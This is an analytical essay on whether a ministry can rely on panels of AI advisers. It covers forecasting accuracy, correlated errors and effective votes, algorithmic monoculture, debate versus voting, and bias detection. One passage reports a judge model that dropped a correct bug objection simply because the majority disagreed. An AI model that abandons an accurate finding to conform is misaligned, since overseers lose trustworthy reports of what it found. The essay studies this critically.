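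Language models already have a public forecasting record. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test, asks about events that have not yet happened, so a model can't have memorised the answers. In October 2025 the institute gave the best language model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081. The institute adjusted the scores for difficulty because the people and the models did not all answer the same questions. These figures suggest that a language model can forecast respectably, but they are a poor guide to the ministry's five advisers. Developers have since replaced the models tested, and a good record on short-term economic and political questions may not extend to the effects of a health measure.

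### When there is no test

One objection to testing is that many policies allow no trial. A government can't try a treaty in two regions, and an epidemic wave may be over before the results arrive. Supporters of testing reply that officials can often still check part of the argument. The twenty invitations, for example, would show whether enough patients want the measure, though not whether it works. Officials may have nothing to sample, however, if the advisers disagree about how a foreign government will react.

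Model changes are harder to deal with. If a developer replaces a model every few months, a record of 440 questions will mostly describe models the ministry no longer uses. When Kirgis and colleagues published their results, they were already planning to repeat the work with newer models. A ministry can require its vendor to keep an old version available, or it can test each new version on a single batch of several hundred questions that will resolve within weeks. Testing this way would show how well the model forecasts a few weeks ahead, but the ministry would have to guess how far that accuracy extends to a policy that takes five years to work.

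No test can settle questions of value. Even after a perfect trial, the minister would have to decide how many prevented admissions justify one harmed patient, and a flawless forecasting record does not make an adviser any more qualified to make that choice for her.

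## Do AI advisers make the same mistakes?

A ministry that can't test the advice has to decide how much weight to give agreement among several AI advisers. That depends on their error correlation, which is how far two advisers tend to be wrong on the same questions. At 0 their errors are independent, and at 1 they are identical. Condorcet's theorem assumes a correlation of 0, and so does the earlier estimate that averaging five advisers leaves about 45% of the error of one.

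Most recent measurements of the correlation between AI advisers' errors are well above 0. But few of them used questions like the ministry's, and one common way of scoring forecasts produces a high correlation even when the forecasts have nothing in common.

### The effective number of votes

Researchers often convert the correlation into an effective number of votes, meaning how many independent advisers would carry as much information as the panel does. Suppose *k* advisers make errors of typical size *s*, and the mean correlation between pairs of them is *r*. The variance of their average error is (*s*²/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For *m* independent advisers it would be *s*²/*m*. The two are equal when

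*m* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For nine advisers with a mean correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Adding more advisers with the same mean correlation barely helps. A hundred would give 2.5 effective votes, and no number of them can give more than 1/*r*, which is about 2.6 here.

If the ministry's five advisers were correlated to this degree, they would be worth 1.95 independent votes, and averaging their answers would leave 72% of one adviser's error, compared with 45% if their errors were independent. Any bias in the same direction across all the advisers would add to this error. Such a bias does not affect *r*, because a correlation is calculated from deviations around each adviser's average.

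### Panels of judges

Much of the evidence comes from language models used as judges, which label or grade text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct.

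| Dataset | Effective votes | Best single model | Majority of nine | Majority if votes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own pattern of errors at each of three levels of difficulty but voted independently of the others. The real panels fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the simulated ones. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or by what a statistical model inferred about their errors, recovered at most 11% of the gap. On MNLI, the panel was wrong on 9% of the items on which all nine judges agreed, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Agreement was still informative, because the panel was wrong on 37% of the items on which the judges were not unanimous.

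Comparing a panel with its best single model is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody can tell which model is best without the correct answers. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the majority vote beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average. That gain would be useful to a ministry with no record of its advisers' past accuracy.

Kohli also estimates that a panel of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on these datasets, about twice as many as the models. I would not rely on this estimate. He drew ten labels at random from each item's pool of a hundred, rather than following the same people across items. The most common answer in each pool also counted as the correct one, so the crowd as a whole could never be wrong, although all nine models could be wrong on the same item.

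In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim made ten judges by giving each of five small open models two different prompts. Each judge picked the better of two answers to a question. The judges' mean error correlation was 0.206, which made the ten equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. Three much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a similar test, but their error correlation was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes.

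A panel with fewer effective votes can be the better one, because advisers that seldom err are more useful than advisers that err often but independently. When Hossain and colleagues combined six strong models with five weaker ones, the panel had 3.83 effective votes and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three strong models alone had only 1.41 effective votes but were right 93.3% of the time.

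The measure can even move in the wrong direction. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct answers on items where judges with a common weakness, a habit of favouring an answer because of its position, had tended to support the losing answer. The majority became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. A ministry that looked only at the effective number of votes would have thought its panel had improved.

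A panel worth only a few independent votes can also beat all its members. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, had seven models check whether product descriptions supported claims such as "the colour is silver". Each model was given three prompts, making 21 judges. The error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, close to Kohli's figures. Yet the majority was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

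This result overstates the panel's accuracy, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted 88.9% of the reference labels without human review when the panel's majority agreed with those labels. An expert later checked 400 of these labels and overturned 12. If that error rate is typical, the panel's true accuracy is about 93%, and nobody knows how the best judge's score would change. The panel probably did at least as well as its best member, but its lead may be much smaller than three points.

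### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

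Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers look right to nearly everybody. Exam writers include them for that reason, so two students who had never met would also agree more than a third of the time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions are included.

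Advice that AI models agree on may also be right. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies. Of the answers that named somewhere to put $10,000, 98% named an index fund. Many human financial advisers would say the same. Collier's work is not peer reviewed. Most of his questions have no correct answer, so the experiment can show that the models' advice is uniform but not that it is mistaken.

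Buying from several companies seems to give a government limited protection against shared mistakes, though it may protect well against a contract dispute. Scarinci and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between judges built on the same model and 0.34 between judges built on different ones. But Kohli found almost the same correlation between models from the same family (0.44) as between models from different families (0.39), and his three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, strong models from different companies were about as correlated as Google's models were with one another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate a panel's diversity.

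### Forecasts and a fault in the measure

Forecasts resemble the ministry's question more closely than sentence labels do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model gave a probability of yes. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent votes. Spiro concludes that they are in effect a single oracle with some noise.

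That conclusion doesn't follow from the figure. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes the two errors correlate, whatever the forecasts are.

The following check is original and does not come from Spiro's paper. Suppose half the questions resolve yes, and two forecasters who know nothing each answer 0.5 plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome adds 0.25 to the variance of each error and also 0.25 to their covariance. The noise adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the variance only. The error correlation is therefore

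0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

So two forecasters whose answers are completely unrelated can have a higher error correlation than Spiro's models. Good forecasters can also have highly correlated errors. Two people who know that a coin is fair will both forecast 0.5, and their errors will be identical on every toss, although neither has made a mistake.

The models may still err together, but the correlation of 0.77 doesn't establish that they do. A better test would be to calculate the correlation separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no, which would give 0 for the two ignorant forecasters. Spiro compares his figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research, but the comparison is fair only if those researchers calculated errors in the same way on similar questions. His better evidence for shared errors is that all three models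 overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Scoring each answer as right or wrong avoids this fault, since two judges that answer by coin toss will err independently. But it is sensitive to errors in the reference labels. If two strong judges err independently on 6% of items, and 2% of the labels are wrong, their measured correlation will be about 0.21. Hossain and colleagues tested for this by reversing up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation hardly changed. However, they used their ten weaker judges, which made so many real errors that the few added by wrong labels made little difference. For models that are right 92% of the time, a small share of wrong labels could account for a good part of the correlation.

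Spiro also checked whether people had picked up the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but no further than one would expect from forecasters who were learning what was going to happen. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out a real one. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them, but an official with no forecasting experience might do so.

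### Why models might err together

An epistemic monoculture arises when many people rely on sources of knowledge that share assumptions and errors. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field grows the same variety. Researchers have proposed several reasons why language models might produce epistemic monocultures.

The most obvious reason for shared mistakes is that developers train their models on much the same text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models about the features of the world's writing systems. The models differed in which scripts they knew well, but they misjudged the same features in the same direction. The study takes this as a sign of common training data. Spiro found that people's forecasting errors before ChatGPT varied by topic in much the same way as AI models' errors, as one would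 expect if the models had learned from what people wrote. Neither result is strong, because scholars disagree about some of the correct answers on writing systems and Spiro compared errors on only five topics. Companies also keep most of their training data secret, so outsiders can't measure the overlap directly.

Similar tuning may also contribute to shared mistakes. Many developers use preference optimisation, in which they adjust a model to favour whichever of two answers a rater preferred. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, compared released versions of the model Tulu 3 from before and after this step. The error correlation between copies of the model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a large one.

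They also built a prediction market, where traders buy shares in an answer and the price serves as the group's probability. Ten copies of a tuned Llama model were worth 1.4 effective votes as traders, and forty copies were worth only 1.5. The traders answered quiz questions about common misconceptions rather than forecasting events. Such questions probably raise the correlation between errors, because a common misconception is an error that many people have written down.

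Begin and colleagues show convincingly that this kind of tuning makes a model more consistent with itself, which matters to an official who asks one chatbot the same question five times. Their evidence that tuning makes different companies' models more alike is much weaker. The correlation between tuned models from four families was 0.40, but we can't attribute that to tuning without knowing the correlation for the same families before tuning. Hossain and colleagues made a small before-and-after comparison of three models, using a different tuning method, GRPO. The correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, though the tuning was brief and used only about 200 examples.

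Some developers also train models on the output of other models, a practice called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that a model trained this way can inherit the original model's exploitable defects, but the paper is about deliberate attacks rather than ordinary bad advice. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. Outsiders can't tell whether shared data, distillation or something else was responsible.

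Finally, models' errors may become more alike simply because the models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even after allowing for company, size and basic design. Two good models will both get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors will fall on the same hard questions, or on questions with a faulty answer key. If this is the main cause, the correlation will probably keep rising as models improve, but there will be fewer errors.

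Officials have limited control over the causes. Kohli reworded the prompt and changed the randomness of the output, with almost no effect on the correlation. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. Begin and colleagues had more success giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. This lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

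### When a better adviser leaves everyone worse off

Correlated errors make a panel worth less than it seems. They can also do harm when separate organisations all use the same adviser. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) analysed firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to all. They proved that the firms can end up with worse employees when they all use the algorithm than when each uses its own evaluator, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any of the evaluators.

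In a small example with invented numbers, two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. The firms choose in random order. A human evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and last 20% of the time. The algorithm ranks her first 66% of the time, second 20% and last 14%.

If both firms use their own evaluators, the firm that chooses first hires the strong candidate 60% of the time. When it overlooks her, the other firm's evaluator has a 70% chance of preferring her to the one ordinary candidate left. One of the firms therefore hires her 88% of the time, which gives each firm a 44% chance of hiring her. If one firm switches to the algorithm, its chance rises to 48% and the other's falls to 42%. The other firm then switches too, because doing so raises its chance to 43%. Both firms now have a 43% chance, down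 from 44% when they used their own evaluators.

The loss occurs because the second firm uses the same ranking instead of an independent one, so it has no separate check when the algorithm ranks the best candidate too low. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. For example, both firms would gain by sharing an algorithm that ranked the best candidate first 90% of the time.

Laboratories choosing among hypotheses and countries choosing among health measures are in a similar position. If twenty health ministries consult the same adviser and its advice omits the best measure, perhaps none of them will try it. With different advisers, one ministry might have tried it and the others could have learned from the result.

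Kim and colleagues looked for such effects in a simulated job market with real résumés, where each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With random rankings, an applicant would have only a 0.3% chance of getting no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants, about 20% of them got none. Some were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of this is error. But as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out, when errors are correlated, the same people can lose out everywhere, and trying another firm helps them less than it should. Kim and colleagues also cite Peng and Garg's argument that a common algorithm can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers tend to get several and can choose among them.

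### Narrowing in science

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett (2024) argue that science is at risk of monocultures of this kind. Scientists who rely on AI tools may come to favour the questions those tools can answer, and the perspectives built into the tools may crowd out others.

Messeri and Crockett warn that scientists who use AI could fall under three illusions without noticing. When a tool predicts a phenomenon well, scientists may believe they understand it more deeply than they do. They may believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tool. They may also believe that the tool has no point of view, although it reflects the people who made it and the data they chose. Messeri and Crockett expect scientists to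 produce more but understand less. Their argument is about what could happen, and they do not measure how often it does.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was 4.63% narrower, and scientists' engagement with one another's work was 22% lower. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards established areas with plentiful data.

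This supports the claim about narrowing but is only weak evidence about AI advisers. Most of the AI in those papers was used to analyse data, not to tell scientists what to study, and was often years older than ChatGPT. The researchers who adopted it may also have already differed from the rest. A 4.63% reduction is modest, and a narrower range of topics does not mean more wrong answers. But if data analysis alone can draw scientists towards the same topics, tools that propose hypotheses might well do so more strongly, and funders should watch for this.

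### The precedent of climate models

Climate scientists have dealt with dependent advisers for much longer. Dozens of research centres run climate models, and assessments often report the average and spread of their results. But many centres have borrowed components, or whole sections of code, from one another. Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, compared the errors of 24 models in simulating twentieth-century climate and found that the 24 were equivalent to only about eight independent models. Removing models from the same centre did not solve the problem, because models from different centres were also similar.

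In *Climate model genealogy*, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) drew up a family tree of climate models based on how similar their results were. Models that shared code generally ended up close together, even when different institutions ran them. Researchers have since developed weights that count near-duplicates less, so that a model does not gain influence merely because several centres have copied it.

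A ministry could do the same with AI advisers by giving two that nearly always err together one vote between them. This would be harder than with climate models. Climate scientists can often trace which models borrowed which components, while AI companies disclose much less. Climate scientists also have more than a century of observations to compare with their models' results. Advisers may also agree for good reasons. All climate models conserve energy, for example, and adding some that did not would make the panel more diverse but less reliable.

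### What would settle the matter for policy

None of these studies set out to measure whether AI advisers make the same mistakes about the effects of public policies. In a suitable test, researchers would ask several current models to predict the results of policy trials that have finished but whose results are not yet public. The models could not have read the answers, and the researchers would not have to wait years for an outcome. Each model would answer several times, without seeing the others' answers.

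Any test of whether AI advisers make the same mistakes should be run twice, once with the same documents for every model and once with each model searching for its own. If the errors are much less correlated when the models search for themselves, officials can make a panel more useful by letting its members look for different evidence. If the correlation is the same, the shared errors come from the models themselves.

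A group of human policy experts should answer the same questions. Any fault in the measure would then affect people and models alike, and a ministry would learn whether five AI advisers are worth fewer votes than the five experts it might otherwise consult. The researchers should also analyse successful and failed trials separately, to avoid the fault in Spiro's measure. To tell a correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.5 between two advisers, they would need about 70 successful trials and 70 failed ones. Collecting that many would be difficult but possible, particularly if several governments pooled their trials.

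Until somebody does this, measurements from other tasks are the best available guide. Kohli, Scarinci and Hossain report correlations from about 0.2 to 0.56, at which a panel of five would be worth between 1.5 and 2.7 independent votes. A minister whose five AI advisers all agree should treat them as roughly two independent advisers who agree.

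## Does discussion among AI advisers improve their advice?

A panel whose members tend to be wrong on the same questions could still give good advice if discussion let a member that is right correct the others. To test this, researchers have to compare the panel's answers after discussion with a vote on the same advisers' earlier answers. Comparing the panel with a single adviser proves little, because a panel benefits from having several answers even without discussion.

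### Separating the vote from the discussion

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison with five copies of one model on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine and formal logic. Each copy answered alone, then read the others' answers and revised its own. The researchers took a majority vote before the first exchange and again after two, three or five rounds. The table gives average accuracy.

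| Model | One copy alone | Vote without discussion | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Voting accounts for all of the panel's advantage in these averages, and discussion reduces it. But for the Qwen model, the gap between voting and two rounds of discussion comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and discussion 76%. On the other six sets, two rounds of discussion did as well as voting (73.4% against 73.2%). For the Llama model, voting stays about 2.5 points ahead even when arithmetic is excluded. It seems safer to conclude that discussion added nothing than that it generally does harm.

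Both models are small, with 7 and 8 billion internal numbers, or parameters. Choi and colleagues ran shorter checks on a 32-billion-parameter model and on three copies of GPT-4, and discussion again made little difference. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) notes that discussion among copies of one model often does no better than voting when both use the same amount of computing.

The way software extracts the final answer from a reply for scoring may explain why some earlier researchers found discussion more accurate than voting. Using an earlier study's extraction method, Choi and colleagues measured 75% accuracy for discussion and 67% for voting on school mathematics. When they told the model to give its answer in a fixed format, discussion scored 89% and voting 94%.

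### Why discussion might leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a mathematical model in which each adviser resembles an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer, the adviser draws a ball at random and puts it back. After each round, it adds one ball of the matching colour for each answer it has read, including its own.

Suppose each of five advisers starts with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of their five answers are right, so each adviser adds three right balls and two wrong ones. Its chance of being right is then

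(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6

In a lucky round, four answers are right and the chance rises to 0.7, and in an unlucky round it falls. Its expected value never changes, which makes the process a martingale.

Discussion can even make the majority vote slightly less accurate. In this example, a majority vote on five independent answers is right 68% of the time. After one round of discussion, all five advisers have been influenced by the same set of answers, so their errors are no longer independent, and the majority is right only 67% of the time.

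In its main form, the proof assumes that all the advisers start with the same beliefs and that each reads every answer. It also assumes, most importantly, that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. An adviser that only counts answers can't learn from a good argument, so the proof describes what happens when advisers don't recognise good arguments, without showing that they can't.

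The experiments suggest that small models often do fail. The copies' mean accuracy stayed roughly level on most question sets, as the theory predicts, but on formal logic the Qwen copies fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds. Choi and colleagues also tried a version in which any copy that gave the right answer had to keep it. A ministry could not use this method, because it requires knowing the right answers in advance. It raised average accuracy after five rounds from 71% to 83%, which shows that copies often gave right answers that the group did not settle on.

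### Seven judges and 600 pieces of code

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) examined how discussion affects disagreement. Seven models from seven providers, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether 600 pieces of code were correct. The correct answers came from running the code on a full set of tests. Each model gave its first verdict without seeing the others. In three further rounds, each model saw the other six verdicts, without names, and up to 400 characters of the reasoning behind each, and then decided again.

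Of the 291 items usable in every round, the judges were unanimous on 39.5% before discussion, 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4% over the three rounds. Before discussion, the majority was wrong on 24 items, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After the third round, it was wrong on 22 items, and all seven judges agreed on the wrong answer for each.

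An official who saw only the final verdicts would have no warning of any of these errors. But the earlier dissent would have been a weak warning, because judges had also dissented on most of the items that the panel got right. Among these 291 items, the blind majority was wrong 9% of the time when somebody dissented and 7% of the time when nobody did. Close votes were a better sign of error. Across all 600 items, the blind majority was right on 65.3% of the 4–3 votes and 85.5% of the others.

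To find out why they converged, Shu repeated the first round and varied what the judges saw. The results below are for the 280 items that were usable in every version.

| What the judges saw | Unanimous verdicts | Share of the full rise |
|---|---|---|
| The code only, first verdict | 43.2% | – |
| A request to look again, with nothing from other judges | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69% |
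| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| The real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% | 100% |

Most of the agreement appeared when the judges reconsidered alone. Adding the reasons to the real verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1), so persuasion explains little of the rise. However, a judge may need more than 400 characters to make a persuasive case. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) similarly reports that copies of one model do better when they correct their own work alone than when they debate without guidance.

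A second look may well make each judge more accurate, since most changes were by dissenters who switched to the majority's verdict, which was usually right. But a vote on the blind verdicts had already cancelled out those individual errors, which would explain why the panel as a whole barely improved.

The evidence that judges conformed to the majority is weaker than Shu suggests. In the ordinary discussion, 96.3% of changes went towards the displayed majority, but judges that were being more careful would also move that way, since the majority is usually right. When judges saw random verdicts instead, 89.5% of changes went towards the displayed majority. But each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", so the majority verdict was "correct" about 99% of the time, ties aside. Judges that only became more lenient on a second reading would therefore have seemed to follow the majority.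 At least one judge did conform. It had found a real bug but dropped its objection, giving as its reason that most reviewers thought the code was correct.

### The items that dropped out

Shu permanently dropped an item if software couldn't find a verdict in even one judge's reply. This removed 277 of the 600 items in the first round and 309 by the third. Replies from one judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, contributed to 256 of the first 277 removals.

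The dropped items were much harder than the rest. Of those dropped in the first round, 31.1% had begun as 4–3 votes, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The blind majority was right on 70.8% of the dropped items and 92.0% of the remaining ones. Comparing all 600 blind verdicts with the later verdicts on the remaining items would therefore have exaggerated the rise in unanimity by about 13 points. Shu avoided this by following the same items throughout, and found the same pattern after removing Doubao from the panel.

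These precautions make the rise in unanimity credible, but they can't show how discussion affects the hard items. The finding that accuracy barely moved comes from cases where the majority was already right more than nine times in ten, so it had little room to improve. But a ministry is more likely to call for a discussion when its advisers are evenly split.

### Deciding when the minority is right

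If discussion seldom lets a correct minority win, another AI system could read the discussion and decide when to overrule the majority. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The three models each answered 1,754 benchmark questions alone, then discussed them for two rounds. They ended in a 2–1 split on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of those, about a quarter.

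GPT-4o, acting as arbiter, read the full discussions and overturned 164 majorities. It was right in 70 of these reversals (42.7%). That is better than siding with the minority at random, but reversals help only if more than half are right, so the arbiter lowered the panel's accuracy by 1.4 points.

He and colleagues also trained a small statistical program to decide when to overturn the majority, using features of the discussions such as whether the minority kept its position and how often other advisers endorsed its reasoning. The program was more cautious. It overturned 48 majorities and was right in 39 of those cases (81.2%), which raised accuracy by 1.7 points. In the other 136 cases where the minority was correct, it kept the majority's answer.

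Even that gain is probably overstated. He and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each set of questions using the same predictions they scored the rule on, and they acknowledge the risk of overfitting. With one cut-off for all the questions, the gain was at most 1.1 points. The rule also has to be trained on past disagreements with known answers, and few ministries have hundreds of those. Its reversals were correct in all 11 cases on school mathematics but in only three of five on common-sense questions, which look more like policy disputes.

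The experiment also shows that discussion need not end in agreement. Its panels were still split on 39% of questions after two rounds, while Shu's judges were almost always unanimous. The questions differed, and Shu had lost many contested items, but the instructions may also explain some of the difference. In this experiment, He and colleagues gave each model a different role, told one to resist conformity, and required all three to say whether they had changed their minds and why.

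### When discussion has helped

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports some of the best evidence for discussion. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used the same two small models as Choi and colleagues, but they drew ten answers from a model and began the discussion with the five most varied. For Qwen, this raised the chance that at least one starting answer was right from 79% to 91%. They also trained the model to state its confidence accurately, on a scale from 0 to 10, and to take account of the others' confidence.

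Advisers now add more balls to the urn for a confident answer than for a doubtful one, which helps only if confident answers are right more often. If three right answers add 1.2 balls each and two wrong answers add 0.7 each, an adviser's chance of being right rises from 0.60 to 0.66.

Averaged over eight benchmark scores, this kind of discussion beat a plain majority vote by 2.4 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, which used only five answers from a model without the extra training. But training the models to pick the best answer, without rewarding accurate confidence, gave gains of only 0.5 and 1.2 points, so the confidence scores seem to matter. A ministry can't retrain its vendors' models, though it could use the models' forecasting records to judge how far to trust their stated confidence.

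Diversity between models might also help. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) makes the strongest claim for discussion, reporting that it beats averaging in four studies when the models come from different families. One study concerns forecasting, so its result will be more relevant to the ministry than any multiple-choice score if other researchers can replicate it.

Other tests of mixed panels have been less favourable. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that panels of different small models mostly did no better than the best panel of identical ones. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), letting one model's answers override another model's majority vote never clearly beat using the stronger model alone.

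The results for stronger models are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while three other models showed no significant change. Even if debate had no effect, there would be a 19% chance of at least one significant result in four tests. Under a different system prompt, which reduced every model's accuracy to little more than 50%, debate significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not GPT-5.2.

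Discussion may also suit some tasks better than others. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had panels of AI models look for defects in written reasoning, and compared discussion with pooling everything the members had found. Pooling caught more of the real defects for the strongest panel, but discussion caught more for a panel of three copies of a weaker model (78.6% against 74.1%). An official who has strong advisers and wants a full list of objections to a measure would therefore probably do better to collect each adviser's objections separately.

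### Blind answers, then outside checks, then discussion

The ministry should first collect the five answers before any adviser sees the others', and keep them on file with their reasons. This alone prevents much of the harm that Shu describes, because officials can still see how much the advisers disagreed at first.

Outside checks should come next and focus on the points where the blind answers differ. Shu tested this order by replacing one judge's vote with the result of running the code on a fifth of its tests. Before discussion, the replacement changed the majority in 8 of 2,037 trials, each time for the better. After discussion it changed no majorities, because one vote can overturn a panel of seven only when the split is 4–3. All eight changes came from two pieces of code, so the result is weak evidence for checking before discussion. It is a better reason not to treat a check as one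 more vote. For example, if a pilot shows that patients stay away, five advisers who expected them to come should not outvote that result.

Discussion comes last, when the advisers can argue from facts that officials have verified. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) offers a sensible prompt, which asks each forecaster what evidence the others raised that it had not considered and tells it not to feel obliged to change its forecast. The ministry could also borrow Shu's control and ask every adviser to reconsider alone before it reads the others' answers. This would help separate changes caused by the others' arguments from changes caused by reconsideration alone. If the adviser at 0.9 keeps its estimate when it reconsiders alone, then drops to 0.6 after reading about the foreign trial, the trial probably caused the change.

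When checks are expensive, officials may want the advisers to discuss the question first, to help them choose which checks to run. Officials lose little by doing this if they have kept the answers each adviser gave before seeing the others'. Whether the discussion comes before or after the checks, they should not count agreement after it as additional evidence that the advice is right.

### From benchmarks to policy

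The experiments by Choi and Shu may understate what discussion can do for policy. The advisers all saw the same material, so none could bring the others new evidence such as the foreign trial. But policy arguments are also harder to assess. An adviser can't check a claim that patients abroad behave differently as easily as it can check a disputed line of code or arithmetic.

The closest evidence on political questions shows how often advisers change their answers, but not whether the answers improve. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had panels of two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 opinion-survey questions on political and social issues. The models' final choices matched their first ones in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Shu's judges similarly kept 88% of their individual verdicts in the first round. The two results look further apart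 than they are because, in a panel of seven, a few changes among the dissenters are enough to make most votes unanimous.

The instructions had a much larger effect on how the discussion sounded. Models that Qian told to be friendly reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies, compared with 10% to 19% for models told to be hostile. A minister who reads a transcript could therefore mistake the effect of a prompt for real disagreement or consensus.

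Researchers could test directly whether discussion improves policy advice by giving one adviser on each panel a document that the others lack. The document would be sound in half the cases and seriously flawed in the rest. If the others moved towards that adviser's view mainly when the document was sound, discussion would be worthwhile. If they moved just as far when it was flawed, the ministry would do better to have officials check the document, send it to all five advisers and average their separate answers.

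## Can comparing advisers reveal hidden bias?

Averaging separate answers removes a bias only if the other advisers don't have it too. A ministry that buys from several vendors may still hope that a slanted adviser will stand out from the rest. To see when it will, suppose officials ask each adviser what percentage of patients will take part in the measure. One can write each answer as

answer = truth + shared bias + own bias + noise

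The shared bias affects every adviser on the panel equally. For example, all five may have learned from surveys in which patients overstate their willingness to take part. An adviser's own bias is its steady tendency to answer higher or lower than the others. Noise is the variation in an adviser's answers when officials ask it the same question again.

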